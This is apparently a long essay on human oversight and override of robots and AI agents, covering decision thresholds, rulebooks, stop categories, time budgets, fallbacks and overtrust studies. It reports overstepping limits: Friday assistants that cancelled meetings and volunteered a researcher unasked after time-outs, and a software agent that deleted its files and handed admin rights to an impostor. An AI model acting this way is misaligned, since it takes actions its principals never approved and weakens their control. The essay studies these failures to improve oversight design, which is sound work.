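Conformal prediction requires a correct answer for every calibration case, which is easy to provide for tasks involving bowls and microwaves. Ren and colleagues extend the method to tasks with several acceptable answers, such as fetching a soda when both Coke and Sprite are on the table, but someone still has to specify which answers are acceptable.

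With Louis's falls, the answer depends on whom the engineers ask. If his daughters-in-law supply the training examples and label the calibration cases, the robot may give "call the family" a probability of 0.97, discard the alternatives and make the call without consulting anyone. It has correctly predicted what his daughters-in-law would say. If Louis had supplied the labels, the robot might have been just as confident about leaving him alone. Yet it would stop to ask which of two similar cups he wanted, a choice that raises no moral question.

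Collecting labels from many people would let the robot detect some disagreements. If 60% of them would call and 40% would wait, a well-calibrated model would give the two options probabilities near 0.6 and 0.4, and with a threshold of 0.25 the robot would keep both and ask. But the guarantee would then mean only that the robot will usually keep the answer that a randomly chosen labeller would give. If 80% side with the family, waiting gets a probability near 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the robot makes the call without asking, even though a large majority among the labellers doesn't settle a disputed case.

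Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, point out that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution, and they doubt that engineers can guarantee a correct system by relying on the values of the people it affects. A robot that uses only its own uncertainty to detect such dilemmas will miss many of them, so it needs another way to detect them.

### Conflicts between rules

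A robot's instructions can show where correct behaviour is not guaranteed. Dennis and colleagues noticed that their unmanned aircraft could not determine which of two plans was more ethical if two contexts overlapped and nobody had ranked a concern from one against a concern from the other. They treated this as a problem for future work, but it is also a useful signal, because it occurs exactly where the policy's writers left a question open.

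The rulebooks method lets designers deliberately leave such questions open. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) introduced the method, and Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, Konstantin Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli developed it in a series of papers, ending with one in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in February 2026. A rule assigns each possible outcome a number, which is zero if the outcome fully complies and higher for worse violations. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority.

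The order may not compare every pair of rules. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) distinguishes three relations between two rules. One may outrank the other, as avoiding collisions outranks using the turn signals correctly. They may have equal rank. Or they may be incomparable, like the safety of property and the safety of animals, which means the order neither ranks one above the other nor treats them as equal. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates a higher-ranking rule less.

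Suppose the rulebook for Louis's robot has four rules. Protecting his life comes first and saving his family's time comes last. Between them are protecting his health and following his wishes, which the rulebook does not rank against each other. Louis has been on the floor for ten minutes, and the robot can call the family or wait. The violation figures are invented.

| Situation and action | Life | Health | Louis's wishes | Family's time |
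| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bleeding heavily: call | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Bleeding heavily: wait | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Apparently unhurt: call | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Apparently unhurt: wait | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If Louis is bleeding, calling is better. It violates his wishes and takes up his family's time, but waiting violates a rule that outranks both. If he seems unhurt, the two actions can't be ranked, because calling is worse for his wishes, waiting is worse for his health, and the only rule above the ones about his wishes and health doesn't favour either action.

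Most robots would never reach this impasse, because their designers add everything into one score. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) classes this as the special case in which every rule has equal rank. If all four rules have the same weight, calling when Louis is unhurt carries a penalty of 4 and waiting carries a penalty of 2, so the robot waits. If the designer triples the weight of health, the penalty for waiting rises to 6 and the robot calls. Either way, the designer's weights settle the question on which Louis and his family disagree, and they may not know the weights exist. In Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*, Wongpiromsarn similarly complains that once the goals are combined into a single number, it is hard to see why the robot did what it did.

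Under a strict ranking, a rule that puts Louis's life first would decide every case and his wishes would never count, because waiting another twenty minutes always carries some tiny chance that he will die. Wongpiromsarn deals with this by giving each rule a threshold. The robot estimates the risk of violating the rule, subtracts the threshold and treats anything below zero as zero. If the threshold for a risk to life is one in 10,000 and waiting carries a risk of one in 100,000, the risk counts as zero and the robot can recognise the conflict between Louis's health and his wishes. Whoever sets the threshold strongly influences how often the robot faces a dilemma.

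It seems reasonable to call a person when the robot's options are incomparable. The robot may already know all the relevant facts, in which case better sensors wouldn't help. It needs a decision about priorities, which somebody with the authority can make. The operator is also less likely to override the robot wrongly, because the robot has no answer that the rulebook ranks as better. Anyone can also read the rulebook to find the pairs of rules that may lead to a call, but they couldn't find such triggers in a language model's probabilities.

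Taken literally, the definition also doesn't settle a conflict between two rules of equal rank. The designer can reasonably settle it by adding weights or tossing a coin, because giving the rules equal rank means judging them equally important, whereas leaving them incomparable involves no such judgement.

Wongpiromsarn and her colleagues do not propose calling a human. She told Iowa State University that people increasingly expect robots to work without human intervention where they may have to bend some rules, and the method identifies every action that the priorities allow. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) avoids incomparable trajectories by requiring designers to rank every pair of rules or treat them as equals. That is sensible for a car that has to act within a second, because a robot with so little time needs a policy set in advance. The people who set that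 policy can use the pairs of incomparable rules to identify what they have to decide.

It matters who fills the gaps in a robot's priorities. Slutsky explains that a law could set the basic priorities and let a company add others consistent with them. The maker of Louis's robot might then rank health above his wishes just to reduce calls to its operators. It would be better to settle that priority in an agreement with Louis before the robot arrives, as some of Draper and Sorell's participants suggested.

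The trigger can also miss conflicts. The robot has to estimate the violations, so it will find no conflict if a faulty sensor wrongly shows Louis in his chair. It will also miss a conflict if nobody wrote one of the rules involved. The robot still needs a monitor and a test of confidence to handle doubts about the facts.

### A robot that saved neither

Some dilemmas involve only one rule. If two people are in equal danger and a robot can reach only one of them, a rule against letting people come to harm applies equally to both. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a small version of this situation with e-pucks, wheeled robots designed for teaching.

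One robot, A, headed for a goal across an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. A square virtual hole with 60-centimetre sides lay in its way. The other robots stood in for people, and could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole. Every half second, a program called the consequence engine simulated about 30 possible next actions for A and predicted what would happen to each robot over the following ten seconds. If A's choice made no difference to the others' safety, A took an action that was safe for itself. Otherwise it took the action least dangerous for them, which usually meant driving into another robot's path to make that robot turn aside.

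Robot A avoided the hole every time when it was alone in the arena. When one other robot headed for the hole, A always intercepted it. Winfield and colleagues then added a second such robot, pointed both at the hole from the same distance, and ran the experiment 33 times.

| Robots saved | Runs |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 14 |
| One | 16 |
| Both | 3 |

A saved at least one robot in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. In some of the failures, A turned towards one robot and then the other until it was too late to reach either. Winfield calls this "dithering" in his blog post *on internal models part 2 ethical robot* (2014).

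The successes were largely luck. The robots never started in exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so the consequence engine sometimes detected one danger slightly before the other, and A went to that robot first. A better simulator would not have solved the problem, and might have made it worse by removing the accidental differences that broke the tie. Proving that A always follows its rule would not have solved it either, because following the rule causes the dithering. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes work on verifying this kind of robot.

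Winfield and colleagues could easily have added a rule for breaking ties, but they deliberately left it out because they thought the choice should be made on ethical rather than engineering grounds. They have a point about any rule that prefers one kind of person to another. But A had another fault. It decided afresh every half second and kept no record of its last decision. If it had chosen at random and stuck to its choice, it would probably have saved at least one robot in most runs without favouring either. Random choice is an ethical policy too, and some people would reject it, but it is hard to believe that anyone would prefer a policy that lets both robots fall into the hole.

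These were toy robots, and the simulations ran on a laptop beside the arena, so the counts can't show how often a real rescue robot would dither, but the timing is still instructive. In one run shown step by step, A detected danger to both robots after 5.7 seconds, and by 10.5 seconds it had missed its chance. A person called for help at 5.7 seconds would have had less than five seconds to look, decide and answer.

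## Choosing how to intervene and how much time it takes

Some forms of override take longer than others because they require more thought. A person could press a stop button in less than five seconds, but could hardly compare two endangered robots and steer a third into the right path in that time.

### What each form demands of the person

Besides the stop, the veto, the restriction and the takeover, operators can use two variants, the pause and prior approval. After a pause, the robot resumes where it left off. Prior approval requires the robot to wait for the operator's consent before acting, whereas a veto lets it proceed unless someone objects.

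*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) ranks interventions on six levels by the mental effort they take. One example is a driver whose car is parking itself. If she sees a group of preschoolers coming, she can halt the car until they have passed (level 1). If it is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree, she can park it herself (level 2) or make it turn back further from the tree this time (level 3). At level 4, she changes a setting to find out what happens. Level 5 covers changes that take effect over some future period, and level 6 covers changes to several systems that affect one another.

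Herrmann does not count an emergency stop as an intervention, because it ends the process and someone has to restart the machine. He thinks people are reluctant to use it for this reason, so they let a process run on when they should interrupt it.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) takes the designer's perspective and proposes a software layer that checks and monitors everything a robot does, with five authority modes that determine what a person may do. The table matches both schemes to the forms of override. Its last two columns are a judgement about typical cases.

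| Form | Herrmann's level | Authority mode in Qin and colleagues | Demand on the person | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | None, since it ends the process | Interrupt-enabled | Notice the danger and react | The robot has no safe state; restarting is slow |
| Pause and resume | 1 | Interrupt-enabled | Notice the danger, then judge when it has passed | The robot resumes too early or not at all |
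| Veto | 1 or 2, as the rejection of a single decision | No separate mode | Understand one proposed action in time to block it | The person misses it, or blocks a right action |
| Prior approval | No separate level | Approval-required, or approval-on-escalation for high-risk actions only | Judge each proposal | Delay; approval out of habit |
| Restriction | 3, or 5 if it applies to a future period | No separate mode; the software can modify an action to fit a limit | Predict what the robot will do under the new limit | The limit blocks something useful |
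| Takeover | 2 | Takeover-enabled | Continuous attention and practised skill | The person misreads the scene or hands back control badly |

The remaining mode, review-only, lets a person inspect what the robot did afterwards, so it is not an override.

Herrmann derived his ranking from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test it on users. He ranks takeover below restriction because people who take control can often rely on routine, while people who change a threshold have to anticipate its effects. That is plausible for a driver sitting in the car. But a call centre operator who hasn't steered Louis's robot for a month has no such routine and has to work out the layout of the room from a camera image, so takeover is probably harder for them than telling the robot to move slowly. It is unclear which of Herrmann's levels that instruction belongs to, because he gives the command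 "slow down" as an example of level 2 and driving slowly through beautiful scenery as an example of level 3.

### The time budget as a sum

An override prevents harm only if everything between the first sign of danger and the robot's standstill fits into the time before the harm:

*detection + alert + understanding + decision + signal delay + stopping < time to harm*

The robot detects the danger and alerts the operator. The operator works out what is happening and chooses what to do. The command then travels to the robot, which needs time to slow down. With a remote operator, the signal delay counts twice, because the picture has to arrive before the command can go back.

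Suppose a mobile robot detects a person standing 3 metres ahead and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. At 2 metres per second it needs 1 metre to stop, so it can travel another 2 metres before braking, and the operator's stop command must arrive within 1 second. At half a metre per second it stops within about 6 centimetres, and the command can arrive up to 5.9 seconds after detection. In general, if the robot is moving at speed *v*, brakes at *a* and detects the person at distance *d*, the command must arrive within *d/v − v/(2a)* seconds.

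The last column of the table assumes that detection, the alert and the signals together take 0.7 seconds, an invented figure.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Latest time for the command | Left for understanding and deciding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 m/s | 1 m | 1.0 s | 0.3 s |
| 1 m/s | 0.25 m | 2.75 s | 2.05 s |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.06 m | 5.9 s | 5.2 s |

(Stopping enters the sum as the time the robot would need to cover its braking distance without slowing down. At 2 metres per second that is half a second, although the robot takes a full second to come to rest.)

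Nobody can make a moral judgement about an unfamiliar scene in 0.3 seconds, but an operator who is already watching might manage a simple one in 5 seconds. Restricting the robot's speed in advance therefore makes a later human judgement possible, and a designer can calculate the limit. If the command takes 4 seconds to arrive, the robot must not exceed about 0.7 metres per second wherever it might first detect a person 3 metres away. Because the limit slows the robot down, there is good reason to apply it only where people are likely to be.

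If a person walks towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, like the nurse in the hospital corridor, there is much less time for the command, about 0.14 seconds at the higher speed and 1.3 seconds at the lower one. With so little time, even a slow robot has to stop by itself.

Detection can also take up much of the available time. Qin and colleagues tested their software only in simulation, where they set the monitor's chance of noticing a violation between 30% and 90%, depending on the environment. If the monitor checked ten times a second and each check were independent, a 60% chance per check would give at least a 95% chance of detection after four checks, or 0.4 seconds. A 30% chance per check would require nine checks, or 0.9 seconds. Real checks are less independent, because a sensor that misses something once will often miss it again for the same reason.

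### Stopping is not always safe

The simplest override is a stop, but engineers distinguish several kinds. IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three:

- A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately.
- A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the machine to rest and then cuts the power.
- A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on.

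An emergency stop has to be category 0 or category 1, so that the machine ends up with no power to move. That makes sense for a factory arm whose brakes close when the power fails.

A humanoid robot that balances on two legs falls over if someone cuts its power. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that some humanoids now approach 200 pounds (about 90 kg) and quotes Michele Silva, of a safety engineering firm, as saying that one "can fall over and crush you". A category 2 stop would keep the robot on its feet, but only if its balancing software still works, and a fault in that software may be the reason for stopping. A category 1 stop would let the robot kneel or sit down before the power goes off, but this takes time and requires working joints. Neura Robotics' founder says the company designed its 176-pound humanoid to try to regain its balance after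 a fault such as an unresponsive knee and, if it can't, to collapse onto itself, which limits the area where someone could get hurt.

If a surgical robot is holding tissue when the power goes off, its gripper may let go or stay clamped in place while the patient moves. An instruction to stop is therefore incomplete unless someone specifies what the robot should keep holding and how firmly. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* concludes that no response is safe for every robot, and that the right one may be to move to whatever condition carries the least risk in the task at hand. Designers have to work out how the robot will do this before they install a stop button.

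There is not yet a dedicated international safety standard for robots that need power to stay upright. According to the original proposal for one, published by the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these machines, the one for industrial robots does not address the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not address industrial settings. ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 to fill this gap. In June 2026 it was a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning ISO had begun consulting the committee on the text. The German standards body DIN lists a planned European version, on which work began in January 2026.

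The ISO standard has a target publication date of about May 2028, according to a talk by Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3. ZDNet Korea covered the talk in February 2026 in *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard. They found it hard to agree on what a humanoid is, so the draft covers any industrial mobile robot that "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether it has two legs, four legs or wheels. It applies only in workplaces that bar or restrict public access, so it would not cover Louis's robot even if that robot walked on two legs.

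### When nobody answers

The operator may be asleep, busy with another robot or cut off by a lost connection, so the robot needs a fallback. Qin and colleagues list retrying a limited number of times, switching to a less risky mode, returning to an earlier safe state and ending the task as options. Returning to an earlier state is harder for a robot than for ordinary software because a robot can't undo some physical actions, such as dropping a cup.

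The designer also has to decide how long the robot should wait. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) studied this problem with software assistants in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. A system with adjustable autonomy changes how much it decides for itself according to the situation. Each member of a research group at the University of Southern California had an assistant called Friday that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations. Friday learned from examples when to decide by itself and when to ask.

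At first, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer, and colleagues sat in meeting rooms waiting for people who never came. The researchers then added a time-out, so that Friday acted alone if the user did not reply within five minutes. One copy of Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after a time-out, and another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

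Scerri and colleagues concluded that a fixed time-out was as bad as waiting for ever, because when the time ran out the assistant had to make a decision it was not competent to make. They replaced it with strategies such as H(5)A, which means "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then act". Their model calculates the value of each strategy from how good each party's decision is likely to be, how likely the person is to answer at each moment, how the harm from waiting grows, and how much harm it does to arrange more time. In the model, the harm from waiting never decreases before a deadline, and waiting past the deadline does no further harm.

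Louis's robot can illustrate the calculation, though the figures here are invented. Suppose he is on the floor and the robot has asked the operator whether to call the family. The operator's decision is worth 10 and the robot's own is worth 4. The operator has a 30% chance of answering each minute. Waiting one minute reduces the value of the decision by 0.5, and the reduction doubles every minute after that, up to a deadline at ten minutes.

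| Minutes the robot waits before acting alone | Expected value |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 6.0 |
| No limit | −7.7 |

The robot should wait another minute if the chance that the operator answers in that minute, multiplied by how much better the operator's decision would be, exceeds the added loss from the delay. Here that product is 0.3 × 6, or 1.8. The loss grows by 1 in the third minute and by 2 in the fourth, so the robot should stop waiting after three minutes. If the chance were below about 8% per minute, the robot should not wait at all.

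The robot can also act to gain time, as Friday could with a single, long enough postponement of a meeting. Louis developed his infection after lying in the cold for hours, so suppose the robot brings him a blanket after three minutes. If this subtracts 0.5 from the expected value but sets the growth of the harm from waiting back by two minutes, the robot should wait two minutes more, and the overall expected value rises to about 7.1. Temporary measures like this are often the best fallback, because they reduce the harm and leave the disputed decision open.

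The group used the improved system for more than six months. Scerri and colleagues report that it consistently made sensible decisions about when to act alone, across many thousands of cases. But they were assessing their own system, and its mistakes disrupted meetings rather than someone's care. Users still wanted to forbid certain actions outright, and the researchers let them. For a care robot, this option matters more than the calculation, because someone has to estimate the cost curve, and Louis's daughters-in-law would make it much steeper than he would.

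When a robot is moving fast, a very short delay can do as much harm as a long one. A robot 3 metres from a person and approaching at 2 metres per second will reach them in 1.5 seconds. That leaves no time to ask anyone, so the robot has to use its fallback first.

### Handing control over and back

A takeover adds two dangerous moments, when the operator gets control and when they give it back. In either, the robot may be left with nobody controlling it, or the operator may be mistaken about who is. An explicit handover avoids this:

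1. The robot asks for help, shows what it is doing and how long it can safely continue, and keeps control in the meantime.
2. The operator accepts with a deliberate act, such as holding down a switch, so that brushing against the joystick changes nothing.
3. The robot gives up control and shows the operator that it has done so.
4. If the operator does not accept in time, the robot carries out its fallback.

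When the operator wants to hand control back, the robot should check that it is within its operating limits and then confirm that it has taken over. The operator keeps control until the robot confirms.

Herrmann prefers interventions that end by themselves. He describes truck drivers who switch off the brake assistant near motorway entrances, where cars cutting in trigger unwanted braking, and who sometimes forget to switch it back on. He proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which it comes back on and signals that it has. This works well for briefly suspending a safety function, but a timer would be dangerous when an operator takes over the robot, because the robot could start moving by itself while the operator was steering it around Louis's legs.

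Banik and Hovakimyan propose a rule better suited to takeovers in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026). In their model, a person can hand control to the robot only if both agree, but can take control from the robot without its consent. If the robot does not ask for help, a person who ought to intervene does so only with probability *p*, which depends on things like tiredness and trust.

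Let *b* be the benefit of putting the person in control, *h* the loss of the person's attention from switching, and *a* the robot's loss from asking for a handover. Leaving the intervention to the person is worth *p·b − h*, where *p* is the probability that the person intervenes without being asked. A handover at the robot's request is worth *b − h − a*. Relying on the person is the best choice only when *b* lies between *h/p* and *a/(1 − p)*, a range that exists only if *p* is at least *h/(h + a)*.

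In the paper's example, *h* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.6. With an attentive operator whose *p* is 0.7, the robot can leave the intervention to them when the benefit is between about 0.43 and 0.67, and should ask for a handover when it is higher. If *p* is 0.3, there is no benefit at which the robot should count on the operator to step in unprompted. It should ask as soon as the benefit exceeds 0.5. (The published switching rule has the robot ask earlier than this when *p* is low. That doesn't follow from the paper's own table of costs and looks like a slip.)

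Designers who expect an inattentive operator should therefore build a robot that asks for help. They can estimate *p* by counting how often operators intervened when they had the chance.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on a simulated drone that had to descend to a given height, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. Their method had a total cost of 40.5, which was 6% lower than when the human controller flew throughout (43.2) and 11% lower than when the autonomous one did (45.6). The paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35% and 47%, which its table of results does not support. The worst strategy gave the human control only while the drone was too far off target, and its total cost of 55.3 was higher than that of never switching.

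But the "human" was a second computer program with a fixed schedule of attention. Control switched an average of 1.8 times in each three-second run, whereas drivers commonly need several seconds to take back control of an automated car even once. The experiment therefore supports the model's logic but provides little evidence about how well a person and a robot would share a task.

### Matching the form to the situation

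The choice of override depends mainly on how much time the operator has after the equipment's delays and on whether the robot can quickly reach a safe state. The boundaries between the rows below are rough and depend on how well the operator already knows the scene. A designer can also change a robot's place in the table. Lowering the robot's speed limit moves it down, and giving a humanoid the ability to kneel reliably moves it from the right-hand column to the middle one.

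| Time left for a person | Safe state close at hand | No safe state close at hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than about 2 seconds | Restriction in advance; the robot stops by itself | Restriction in advance; the robot makes the least risky transition its designers have prepared |
| About 2 seconds to a minute | Stop or pause by the operator; the robot stops by itself if nobody answers | Veto of the next action while the robot keeps its balance or its grip; takeover only if the operator is already watching and ready |
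| More than a minute | Pause, followed by prior approval of the next action or by takeover | Restriction to slow, gentle movements to buy time, followed by prior approval of each step or by an explicit handover |

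## Who may override, and how well people do it

Once a designer has chosen a form of override, someone must be authorized to use it. That person has to notice the problem and act within the time budget. Experiments suggest that people often fail to do so, even when they are looking directly at the danger.

### Six parties and one robot

The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that a button is only part of what it takes to stop a machine. He asks four questions about any stop:

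- What can people stop, how quickly, and at what risk of causing other harm?
- Who may stop it, under what conditions and against whose objection?
- What evidence justifies stopping it?
- Whose knowledge counts when people judge that evidence?

Perez writes mostly about software agents, but the questions apply equally well to robots, whether the override is a veto, a restriction or a takeover. Suppose Louis breaks his hip and spends a month in a clinic where a robot lifts patients out of bed. The clinic owns the robot, a nurse runs the ward, and patients have visitors. A remote operator supervises the robot, and the manufacturer can change its software. The table gives one reasonable set of answers, which are not Perez's.

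| Party | What they may do | Evidence they need | What they know best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Louis, the patient | Stop the robot; refuse anything it does to his body | His own wish | What he wants and where it hurts |
| Nurse | Use all four forms of override; restart the robot | A danger or a medical reason | The patients and the room |
| Visitor | Stop the robot | A danger that anyone could see | What is happening in front of them |
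| Remote operator | Use all four forms, but restart only with the nurse's agreement | A request for help or an abnormal reading | The robot's condition |
| Clinic, as owner | Restrict the robot or withdraw it from the ward | A pattern of incidents | Its own records |
| Manufacturer | Restrict every robot of the same model | A fault that could affect them all | The software |

More people are allowed to stop the robot than to restart or steer it. A needless stop usually wastes a few minutes, whereas a visitor who could steer the robot might hurt someone. This works only if stopping is safe, so pressing the button mid-lift should make the robot lower Louis onto the bed instead of cutting the power. Chemical plants have a similar problem, because an abrupt halt can cause the gas release that people wanted to prevent. Perez notes that US federal law therefore assigns the plants' emergency shutdown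 to "qualified operators".

That rule has a drawback, since the worker who first sees the hazard may not be a qualified operator. Under federal law, he may only refuse work that he reasonably believes would kill or seriously injure him. After a 2012 refinery fire in Richmond, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. A clinic can go further and let anyone press the stop button if its robot can put a patient down safely.

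The parties will sometimes disagree. If the manufacturer finds a fault and wants to disable every robot at noon, the nurse should be able to delay this until Louis is back on the bed, because she can see him and the manufacturer can't. If the nurse wants the robot to walk him down the corridor and he refuses, his refusal should override her instruction as long as he is competent to decide. Perez's questions show which answers a clinic has to write down before the robot arrives, though they don't supply those answers.

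A stop button doesn't help when a robot fails to act, so a visitor who finds Louis on the floor beside an idle robot also needs a way to call the nurse. Perez describes a similar case, in which an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. The child can see the danger, but the system gives her no way to act on it.

### Checking who is giving the command

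The robot can respect these roles only if it can tell the parties apart. Perez cites a documented case in which a software agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. A robot that accepted commands from anyone calling himself the nurse would have the same weakness.

Attackers can also target safety equipment. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

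The usual precautions are to give each person separate credentials, allow each role only the commands it needs, encrypt the connection and keep a log of who did what. Perez adds that a stop should depend on controls the system cannot alter or disable. For a robot, this means keeping the override circuit separate from the software it is meant to stop.

Security checks also take up time the operator needs to intervene. If the operator has to type a password after the alarm sounds, the twenty seconds this takes may be all the time available. Operators can sign in at the start of a shift instead. A physical button on the robot needs no password, because only someone in the room can reach it. A prankster in the room could press it, but that would only make the robot put its patient down.

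### A button nobody pressed

The stop button on an escalator has almost everything Perez asks for. Anyone may press it, the danger is visible, and stopping is generally safe. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught him and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and two briefly pulled at him, but none pressed the marked button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

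The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. In July the same escalator trapped another rider, and this time it was stopped within about two minutes. The campaign may have helped, but so may the news of McCluskey's death, the time of day or luck, and two incidents are too few to show which mattered.

Publicizing an override can also invite misuse. Officials in Washington at first didn't advertise the stop buttons on their escalators because they feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. They ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider.

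### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also studied how often people stop AI systems that are causing harm. He took 1,480 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, used 80 to develop his method and coded the other 1,400. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified every incident independently. Perez resolved their disagreements using a procedure he had set beforehand and judged the hard cases himself.

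Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, nobody and nothing stopped the system. In 340 of those 972, a stop was available but unused, as on the escalator. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but did not exist, and he classified these by whether legal authority or technology was missing.

| Type of incident, where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing |
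| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 506 | 126 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Systems acting by themselves over several steps | 5 | 30 |

For robots, the bottom row is the most useful, because the physical harms include 18 technical gaps that involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly self-harm or bad medical advice. Of the 30 technical gaps in the bottom row, 15 involved vehicles and 8 involved robots, including a security robot that collided with a small child in a shopping mall in 2016. Giving a guard the right to stop that robot would have achieved little, because neither the robot nor anyone else detected the danger in time.

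These numbers are small and depend on difficult judgements. The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of incidents. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.32. Perez reports no such figure for the choice between legal and technical gaps, and he did not plan the breakdown by type of harm in advance. He also rechecked 24 of the harder and more serious incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

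It is also not entirely clear what counts as a "stop". Perez counts Uber's suspension of its test programme in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, but not the mall's decision to dock its robots within days of the collision. Only 32 of the 241 stops were automatic cut-offs in real time. The rest came from companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers.

The study can't show how often operators fail, because its database usually omits their successes. When a remote operator stops a robot before it hits anyone, there is usually nothing to report. To find out how well people do, researchers have to test them with a machine that is about to go wrong.

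### Following a robot that has already failed

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, did this by staging a fire. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the doorway the volunteer had come in by, which was marked with exit signs. A hidden researcher controlled the robot throughout, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016).

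All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers also ran smaller exploratory studies with other kinds of failure. Computerworld reports that five people followed the robot after an experimenter had told them it was broken, and that two followed it towards a dark room with furniture piled inside. Robinette told R&D World (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016) that, of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and three left by the marked exit.

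Only about 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot make a mistake. Even if all 13 followed it, the share who would do so in a similar population could plausibly be as low as 79%. Most of the volunteers were college students. Following the robot was also not obviously foolish, since the smoke was in the hallway they had come through and the robot was pointing to another exit. The dark room test is better evidence of misplaced trust, because the room had no visible exit and most people still did not leave the way they had entered.

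Later experiments found much less obedience. Alan Wagner, one of Robinette's co-authors, describes an online study in which a robot guided people through a virtual building. Wagner, in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, gives the share who followed its directions in the emergency:

| What participants had seen | One robot led them all the way | Several robots pointed the way |
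| --- | --- | --- |
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| An earlier mistake | 60% | 19% |
| A crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Both | under 12% | 3% |

When a single robot led people, a past mistake alone deterred fairly few of them from following it, while a mistake together with a fleeing crowd deterred nearly everyone. However, participants at a computer are in no danger, and Wagner reports that his group had mixed success confirming simulation results with physical robots. The Georgia Tech researchers suggested that people under time pressure in a realistic emergency may treat the robot as an authority.

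The people in these studies were untrained volunteers, not operators. They had no duty to supervise the robot and were deciding about their own safety. A professional might be more sceptical, but we can't safely assume that a recent mistake alone will make an operator distrust a robot.

### Eyes on the road

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) describe three test-track experiments with 106 Volvo Cars employees. Each participant rode in a car that followed another car, steering and keeping its distance almost perfectly by itself. The researchers told participants to supervise the car at all times and said they could override the automation by steering or braking. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal a stationary dummy car or a bag of rubbish, which the driver would reach in about three seconds.

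In the first experiment the test car braked by itself. In the other two it did not, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Some of the 76 had received reminders whenever they looked away from the road, and some had to keep their hands on the wheel. One group of experiments also included classroom training, about a week beforehand, on what the car could not do. The reminders kept people's eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel but did not prevent the crashes. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers who crashed had expected the car to deal with the object and did not understand that they needed to act.

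The expected-value test's *c*, the chance that a person corrects a wrong decision, was at most 0.72 here, even with an attentive driver in the car and an obstacle directly ahead. The drivers may have been too trusting because they worked for the manufacturer, there was no other traffic, and a backup safety driver rode with them. But they had ridden in the car for only half an hour, and in one experiment it had drifted out of its lane halfway through. An owner may trust the car even more after a year of smooth driving.

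### Why reliable machines make poor supervisors

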